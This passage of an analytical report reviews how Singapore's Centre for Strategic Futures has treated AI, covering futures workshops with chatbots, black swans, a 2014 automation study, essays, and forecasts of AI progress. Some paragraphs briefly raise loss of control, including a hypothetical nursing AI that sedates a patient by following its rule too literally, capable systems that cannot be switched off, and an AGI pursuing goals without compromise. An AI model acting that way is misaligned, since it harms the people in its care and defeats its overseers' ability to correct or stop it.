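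CAST first worked with colleagues to identify five strategic questions about AI, then used them to develop four futures. The team built each future on a use of AI, such as extremely personalised learning, the measurement of every skill, or AI systems that look after public memory, and exaggerated that use until it upset normal expectations. It described each future under the same three headings: work (what daily tasks feel like), workplace (how the institution runs) and workforce (roles, skills and power). Labels such as "Deskilling Drought" and "Red Team Reality" helped participants compare the futures with each other and with the present.

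The team also invented personas, characters with conflicting attitudes who live in these futures, and built a chatbot for each future that answered as if it were there. Participants had some starter prompts, but CAST encouraged them to ask their own questions. For example, a training manager might have asked the chatbot for a deskilled future, "Who repairs the benefits system when the AI fails?"

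CAST reports three lessons:

1. Preposterous futures can help people unlearn the habit of imagining business as usual with some AI added, provided that a stable frame and concrete questions keep the stories usable.
2. Personas turn abstract ideas into effects on particular people. They also act as a mask, since a participant can raise something from a character's point of view that might not otherwise have come up.
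3. A chatbot can itself be a foresight product. Participants can take a scenario in directions its writers did not plan, and their conversations leave a shared collection of small stories, feelings and odd cases to explore later.

The second lesson is the most convincing, because officials in a hierarchy often have doubts they would rather not voice as their own. The third needs more caution, because a chatbot makes up details from patterns in existing text and so may lead people back to familiar ideas of the future while seeming inventive. The published account reports no outcomes, such as whether participants' assumptions changed or whether the college altered any course, so the lessons are the organisers' impressions of a method that looks promising.

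### Wildcards, black swans and black elephants

A wildcard is a surprising event that is judged improbable but would have very large effects. The glossary's example is an asteroid hitting a large population centre, though a wildcard can also be an opportunity. The Centre was already treating wildcards together with emerging issues in *Foresight 2012*. Its 2040 deck contains five wildcards, which the Centre describes as "game-changing", and teams can use the deck to stress-test their policies.

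Nassim Taleb's black swan is an extreme event that people do not expect and explain only afterwards. The name comes from the old European belief that all swans were white, which lasted until explorers found black ones in Australia. An asteroid strike is a poor example because astronomers already look for asteroids. The glossary gives the internet and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as examples.

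Peter Ho describes the "black elephant" in an essay for the Centre for Strategic Futures. A cross between a black swan and the elephant in the room, it is a problem that everyone can see but nobody wants to deal with. When it does damage, everyone acts surprised. Ho's example is Ebola, which began as a small outbreak in Guinea in 2013 and went on to kill more than 10,000 people, although early action could have stopped it. Because people already know about a black elephant, they need a reason to act more than they need further information.

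Ho calls SARS a black swan for Singapore but concludes that disease outbreaks are black elephants. These can both be true if the label depends on who is looking and when. Taleb gives the example of a turkey that a butcher feeds every day until Thanksgiving, when its slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. In early 2003, the SARS virus was new and Singapore's doctors did not know how it spread. After that, another outbreak was a known risk, and for any government that neglected to prepare, it was a black elephant.

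### Testing the terms on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year after the Centre made its 2040 deck. The release is a good test of the three terms because people's knowledge of what was coming varied so much.

A schoolteacher who set weekly essays and had never heard of language models had good reason to call ChatGPT a black swan. The teacher had not expected anything like it, it undermined a basic method of assessment, and within months commentators were explaining why it had been inevitable. For many AI researchers, it met none of these three criteria. OpenAI had offered an earlier model, GPT-3, to developers since 2020, and researchers were surprised mainly by how many people wanted to use a chatbot built on similar technology. For a university administrator who had seen GPT-3 write passable essays and left the exam rules unchanged, ChatGPT was a black elephant.

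The Centre's position is harder to classify. It had noticed both conversational AI and job disruption, but Parkash discussed the first mainly as a matter of relationships and the second mainly as a threat to blue-collar workers. A card that said "By 2023, a free chatbot writes essays, letters and computer code for anyone who asks" would have joined the two. Most officials in 2021 would probably have thought it improbable, which would have made it a proper wildcard. (It is of course much easier to write that card now, which is the hindsight that Taleb warns about.)

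So whether an event is a black swan depends at least as much on the organisation as on the event. A ministry that has just been surprised can ask who already knew. If its own junior staff had been using GPT-3 for a year, it needs better ways to hear from them, and another scanning programme would waste money. The Civil Service College already calls job displacement from AI a real threat, so a government that does nothing about it cannot later call it a black swan.

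### Readiness and lists

Black swans are hard to prepare for because they are, by definition, outside expectations. Once somebody has written an event on a card, it is no longer unexpected, so no deck can contain a black swan. A deck might even make things worse if officials who have rehearsed some shocks feel ready for ones they have not rehearsed.

The Centre would answer that it uses the cards to practise readiness. The Centre and the Civil Service College say that scenario planning can build a "contingency mindset" and the ability to react quickly. The Centre also draws on the anthropologist Limor Samimian-Darash, who separates unexpected events that fit existing categories from novel ones that do not. It concludes from her research on national preparedness exercises that readiness depends less on prediction than on institutions that can work with the unknown.

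The response to SARS supports this. Ho recounts how the armed forces and police put whole divisions at the health authorities' disposal, and how Singapore's defence laboratories and technology agency produced a contact-tracing system and infrared fever screening within weeks. These organisations weren't built to fight a coronavirus, but they could help because they had spare people and skills, which Ho calls "fat" in the system and which an efficiency review might well have cut. Financial reserves work in a similar way. In the global financial crisis, the government drew on its national reserves for the first time to help pay for a package of 20.5 billion Singapore dollars, part of which encouraged firms to retrain workers instead of dismissing them.

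This is a good reply to the objection, but it gives officials no way to decide how much spare capacity is enough, since any reserve looks wasteful until it is needed. Some shocks also require specific preparation. Soldiers can help trace contacts at short notice, but masks have to be stockpiled in advance. For AI, general readiness might mean having engineers in government who can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves, while a specific precaution would be a tested way to pay pensions by hand if an AI agent corrupts the records. A wildcard about failing agents would be useful if it led someone to run that test, even if a different failure eventually occurred.

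## How the Centre has framed automation and artificial intelligence

The Centre for Strategic Futures first took up AI as a question about jobs. In a 2012 exercise, the government assessed more than 300 emerging issues by their effect on policy, its own readiness for them, and whether they needed attention within five years. Decision-makers then voted automation the greatest concern. The Centre studied it with the Ministry of Manpower in 2014 and published the results in *Foresight 2015* (2015).

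### The 2014 study of automation and jobs

The team wanted to know which occupations machines could take over in the next 20 years, and how the government should respond. It started from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had rated how easily machines could do each occupation in the United States. The Ministry of Manpower had rated jobs in Singapore by how wages rise with age, its measure of a "good job". The team combined the two ratings with workforce data and concluded that more than a third of the jobs held by citizens were at risk within 5 to 20 years, compared with Frey and Osborne's figure of nearly half for the United States.

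"At risk" here means that machines could technically do the job. Firms may still choose not to buy them, so the team also interviewed about 30 business owners, educators and industry professionals, and looked closely at four occupations.

| Occupation | What machines would do | What would happen to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision engineering | Small robots that are quick to reprogram would handle short production runs | Few job losses at first, because firms were buying robots to cope with a labour shortage |
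| Accounting | Software would prepare accounts and tax returns and write basic reports | Within 5 to 10 years, accountants would spend more time advising clients and interpreting data |
| Nursing | Machines would help to move patients and dispense medicines | Nurses would give patients more personal attention, and hospitals would need about as many of them |
| Driving | Driverless vehicles would replace drivers | The greatest risk of displacement, with few easy routes into other work |

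The finding about drivers also matters for other workers, because people who lose a job often turn to work they can learn without a diploma, as when a laid-off technician drives a taxi for a year. Automation could therefore remove these fallback jobs just as more people needed them. Many of the workers in them are also older and would find retraining harder. The Centre for Strategic Futures didn't assume that new industries would absorb them, since in 2010 only 0.5% of American workers were in industries that had not existed ten years earlier.

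The team nevertheless advised the government to speed up automation, with grants for robots, help for the firms that install them, and fewer regulatory barriers. One Singaporean manufacturer had bought two robotic arms, which raised its efficiency by 40% and let one worker do the work of four. This helps a country short of labour, as long as the displaced workers can find other work. The team recommended subsidised training for them. It also mentioned a basic income and a shift of taxes from labour to capital, but raised an objection to each and recommended neither.

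### Two essays from 2017

By its 2017 issue of *Foresight*, the Centre for Strategic Futures was treating the future of work and the nature of AI as separate subjects. In "The Human Cloud in the Future of Work", Derrick Cham asked whether skilled remote workers could fill jobs that employers could not fill locally. In a 2016 survey of 42,300 employers, 40% had trouble filling jobs. Cham expected online platforms to match more people with distant work, and virtual reality and touch sensors to extend remote work to services such as physiotherapy. The essay has no fixed time horizon, though Cham cited a survey in which 34% of business leaders expected most of their full-time staff to work remotely by 2020. Cham thought governments would have to rethink how they manage the movement of people, and might compete for remote workers with digital services like Estonia's, which let foreigners sign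 contracts and pay taxes online.

Cham's essay mentioned job losses from AI only to set them aside, which now looks like its main omission. One platform Cham described split each client's project into tasks and found a freelancer for each. Tasks that a client can specify well enough to give to a stranger abroad are also among the easiest to give to an AI agent.

Hannah Chia's "Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?" followed the defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. Chia asked what people should really worry about, and discussed three problems:

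- Inequality. Industrial economies and mass armies needed ordinary people, which helped to make equality a common ideal. If AI makes many of them unnecessary, power may pass to technology companies.
- Inscrutability. Suppose a system identifies people at risk of cancer with 90% accuracy but can name only half of the risk factors. Should a doctor treat a patient without knowing why that patient is in danger?
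- Ethics. Sensible rules can have terrible results. A nursing system programmed to protect life might keep a patient sedated so that the patient could never take the risk of leaving the room.

Chia gave no time horizon and mainly advised governments and companies to discuss AI openly with the public. Chia also called the idea that AI will outwit and control humans a "red herring", arguing that all three problems are really about human values.

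This argument is weak because inequality can be a human problem while a machine also escapes human control. The nursing system is a small example of lost control, since it follows its instructions in a way its operators never wanted. They could presumably switch it off, but the worry is that people might not be able to switch off much more capable systems. Chia does not discuss why that worry is mistaken.

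### Work, identity and a workshop on risk

The Centre for Strategic Futures and Civil Service College returned to jobs in the 2019 issue. In "Say Hello to the New Work Order", Angel Chew and Liana Tang asked how automation and gig work would affect people's identity, mental health and ties to each other. They crossed two uncertainties, whether there would be more or less work for people and whether it would come as jobs or as separate tasks, and wrote three short scenarios:

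- Gigworld has less work, mostly in tasks. People piece together an income from tedious gigs, and older freelancers who cannot afford to retire open schools for younger ones.
- Slowdown has less work, mostly in jobs. Office workers go home at 4pm, tax revenue falls, and technology companies start handing out welfare. People report being happier and have more children.
- Second-Class Skills has more work, but the best of it needs skills that most people cannot acquire. Some join movements against AI, a few of them violent.

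The third scenario is the most useful because retraining fails in it even though the government tries hard and work is plentiful, which directly challenges the advice from 2014. Chew and Tang did not date their scenarios. Their advice was mostly social, including better mental-health support for gig workers and new places for people from different backgrounds to meet if the workplace stopped providing them. They feared that isolated workers would look for company in online worlds or religious groups, which could deepen religious divisions.

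The same issue contains "A Shared Fate", a report on a workshop about risk and AI held on 5–7 September 2018. The Centre organised the workshop with the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Singaporean officials took part alongside people from universities and industry. The report names none of the participants and seldom gives their backgrounds, so a reader usually cannot tell whether an opinion came from an AI developer or a civil servant.

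Much of the discussion was about AI's effects on thought and society. Some participants feared that people would become spectators while machines produced knowledge, or that everyone would start to think alike because they used similar systems. Participants disagreed about AI's effect on inequality. One expected AI to make the analysis of tumour scans cheap enough for poor countries, while another thought that people able to exploit AI would pull further ahead. Another concern was "tech colonialism", in which weaker countries come to depend on AI from the United States and China.

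The participants also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One warned that an AGI given only goals would pursue them without compromise, and suggested raising it like a child for about 15 years before letting it act on its own. But an autonomous being would have to count as a moral agent, even though people would presumably have built it to serve them.

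The most practical warning was that countries that think they are in an international race may cut corners on safety and come to see competitors as enemies. The workshop's proposed response was international cooperation, modelled on pandemic control. For companies, the report recommends that AI ethics ideally be "largely self-regulatory", with regulators checking that AI meets the standards firms already have. This is hard to reconcile with the warning about a race, because a company that is racing has more reason to relax its own standards.

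### From collective intelligence to the handbook

In *Promises and Perils*, Tse (2021) examines how digital networks are changing the ways people solve problems together, and describes AI as a participant in groups and a means of coordinating very large numbers of people. Tse thinks governments could use such networks themselves, for example by having citizens and experts check news together instead of relying on a central fact-checker. The essay discusses emerging practice and gives no timeline. It carries a disclaimer that it is a personal view and not the Centre's official position. Its claim that people and AI do better together than either does alone needs more support, since the medical example relies on a link to the website of Unanimous AI, a company that sells such a system.

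In its 2026 handbook, the Centre for Strategic Futures gives two pages to "AI and Foresight". They treat AI first as a tool, and recommend four uses that the Centre expects to stay reliable however AI develops:

- summarising material, or finding places to start reading;
- explaining a difficult subject at the reader's level;
- challenging an argument, for example by imitating a thinker who would disagree;
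- being "productively strange", because AI sometimes represents the world in ways people would not.

The summary in the Centre's report on its October 2021 conference about power is labelled as created by generative AI. Using AI for summaries is riskier in horizon scanning. A model that condenses fifty articles will tend to keep what they have in common, so it could leave out a weak signal, which may be a single odd sentence in one article.

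The handbook also warns that people can lose skills they hand over to AI, and that AI cannot supply an organisation's values or priorities. An official could ask a model for ten objections to a plan for AI tutors, but would still have to decide whether cheaper lessons justified less contact with teachers.

The Centre also treats AI as a subject of foresight "in its own right", a fast-moving source of new behaviours, risks and possibilities. Its advice here is only to "observe closely", because it acknowledges that what it has written may soon be out of date. Officials who have to make decisions about AI this year will need to look elsewhere in the handbook.

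The Centre warns against looking only at technology. Its example is *The Jetsons*, a cartoon whose writers imagined a future full of robots and holograms but could not imagine that Jane Jetson might care about much besides family and fashion. The same mistake today would be to picture a school with an AI tutor for every child and assume that parents, exams and working hours stay as they are.

### How much room for loss of control and misuse

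The Centre's own essays rarely make that mistake. They mostly discuss how AI affects jobs, trust and social ties, and whether the state can respond. The Centre also remains interested in unequal outcomes. The theme of the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Futures Conversation 2026* (2026) is a "K-shaped world", a term that usually describes economies in which some groups rise while others fall.

Loss of control gets much less attention. Chia dismissed it in a sentence, and the workshop covered it in a few paragraphs about AGI, although one of the workshop's partners exists to study threats to humanity's survival. The workshop report does not explain how an AI system might cause a catastrophe or what a government could do to prevent one. One participant fairly complained that journalists exaggerate AI risks with references to *The Terminator*, but exaggeration in the press doesn't show that the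 risk is small.

The most vivid examples of deliberate misuse are in the short stories that end the 2019 issue. In Phyllis Ho's "Winners and Losers", the police release a hacker within 48 hours because his allies threaten the water supply. In Yip Jia Qi's "Crossing the Street", the state gives every adult a phone that collects data for AI, and a laser in orbit kills a man for jaywalking. These stories are better warnings about criminals and governments than anything in the essays on AI, but a ministry couldn't learn from them which safeguards to build.

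Singapore's size may explain this emphasis. The Centre wrote in 2015 that small countries cannot change the world but can adapt to it. Singapore can quickly subsidise workers' training, but it has little power over how an American or Chinese company trains a model. Other parts of the government also deal with AI safety. *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026) welcomed researchers to a conference on the subject that Singapore hosted in May. The Centre may also have covered catastrophic risks in unreleased work for officials.

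Still, a small country has to prepare for some disasters because it cannot prevent them. Singapore could not have stopped SARS from emerging, but its hospitals had to prepare for new viruses anyway.

### The test of pace

The Centre renews its decks of driving forces every three to five years, and AI now changes a great deal in that time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon on its tasks, which mostly involve software, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

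At that rate, the length of task AI can do would double ten times in three years. If AI could do a one-hour task when the Centre wrote a deck, it could do 1,000-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work, by the earliest date for a new deck. The rate may not hold, and other kinds of work may change more slowly. But even at half the speed, AI would go from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks, or about four working days.

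Peter Ho had recognised this difficulty by 2019, when he listed AI among the risks with a fast "clockspeed", which leave governments too little time and information to manage them. The Centre has quicker tools than its decks. It has identified emerging issues continuously since about 2016, and another ministry also sends officials a fortnightly newsletter on digital technology. Infrequently updated decks do the most harm when officials keep sorting this news into categories that are five years old.

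The Centre's usual reply that foresight isn't prediction would apply here too, since foresight doesn't try to predict when things will happen. The record of AI forecasting gives this reply some support. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly all forecasters had expected too little progress. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. A ministry that had prepared for both slow and fast progress would have done better than one that relied on a good forecaster.

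That works only if somebody has written the fast scenario, and dates matter again once people have to act. The range "within 5 to 20 years" reflects the real uncertainty, but it wouldn't have helped a 45-year-old clerk decide in 2014 whether to take a three-year accounting course. The clerk would use the qualification for two years if machines took over the work in 5 years, and for seventeen if they took 20.

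Some of the Centre's mistakes were about what could be automated rather than when. The 2014 team listed communication, persuasion and the creative arts among the skills that are "uniquely human and not automatable", and advised schools to concentrate on them. AI now writes persuasive arguments and produces pictures and music on request. In the Centre's own terms, the team treated a critical uncertainty as predetermined. It could have prepared for this without guessing the year by asking what schools should teach in case machines learned to persuade.

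### Evidence of influence on policy

The best-documented link between the Centre's work on AI and a policy-making body is the 2014 study, which the Ministry of Manpower helped to carry out. The ministry also planned a second study of jobs with low barriers to entry, which would consider how to protect vulnerable workers. The first study therefore affected at least the ministry's research plans. Showing that it changed policy would require further evidence, such as a budget paper that cites it or an official who can name a decision it changed.

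The timing of the larger programmes doesn't show that the Centre influenced them, and the Centre doesn't claim credit for any of them in its account of the automation study. The team recommended subsidised training, and the government launched SkillsFuture in 2015. But Singapore had charged employers a levy to pay for training since 1979, so it might well have expanded training anyway. The Smart Nation programme began in late 2014, while the Centre was studying automation, and the first national AI strategy came out in 2019, the year after the workshop with Cambridge. Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, describes a second AI strategy in 2023 and a National AI Council in 2026. By 2023, ChatGPT had given governments a reason to think about AI even if they had no foresight unit.

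The Centre describes its access to people who make such decisions. In July 2015, for example, the economist Mariana Mazzucato visited for talks with the agencies that were setting Singapore's 19-billion-dollar research strategy for 2016 to 2020. The visit shows that the Centre could bring an outside thinker to these agencies while they were planning, but it doesn't show that they spent any of the money differently as a result.

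The Centre for Strategic Futures admits in its handbook that the impact of foresight "is not always immediate or measurable". It suggests looking for other signs, such as whether colleagues share the work, discuss ideas they once thought impossible, or spot changes earlier. Johari and Wee, in slides about the Centre for a United Nations audience, also list impact that is hard to observe among its challenges. They are probably right that a workshop can affect a decision years later without anyone remembering the connection. But an entertaining workshop with a mistaken message could also get colleagues talking, so the Centre needs some way to check whether the ideas were good.

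Independent assessments are of limited help in judging the Centre's work on AI. Beat Habegger's comparison of foresight in Britain, Singapore and the Netherlands (2010) and Tuomo Kuosa's study of Finland, Singapore and the European Union (2011) are both too early to judge it. In a 2021 report for the UK's Government Office for Science, the School of International Futures examined what makes foresight last within governments. It found "no silver bullet" and recommended thinking of foresight as an ecosystem. If so, it will always be hard to credit a decision to one unit.

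The most direct challenge came from within Singapore, where Jayakumar and Kuah (2020) suggested in *Limits to strategic foresight*, a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, that it was time to revisit the main principles of the country's foresight work. (Shashi Jayakumar is not the minister who answered questions about the security secretariat's scanning programme.) Their subtitle proposes the wisdom of crowds as a remedy. Crowds may well notice things that a small unit misses, but it is not clear that they would have helped forecast the pace of AI, since the public's forecasts were among the furthest off in Todd's review.
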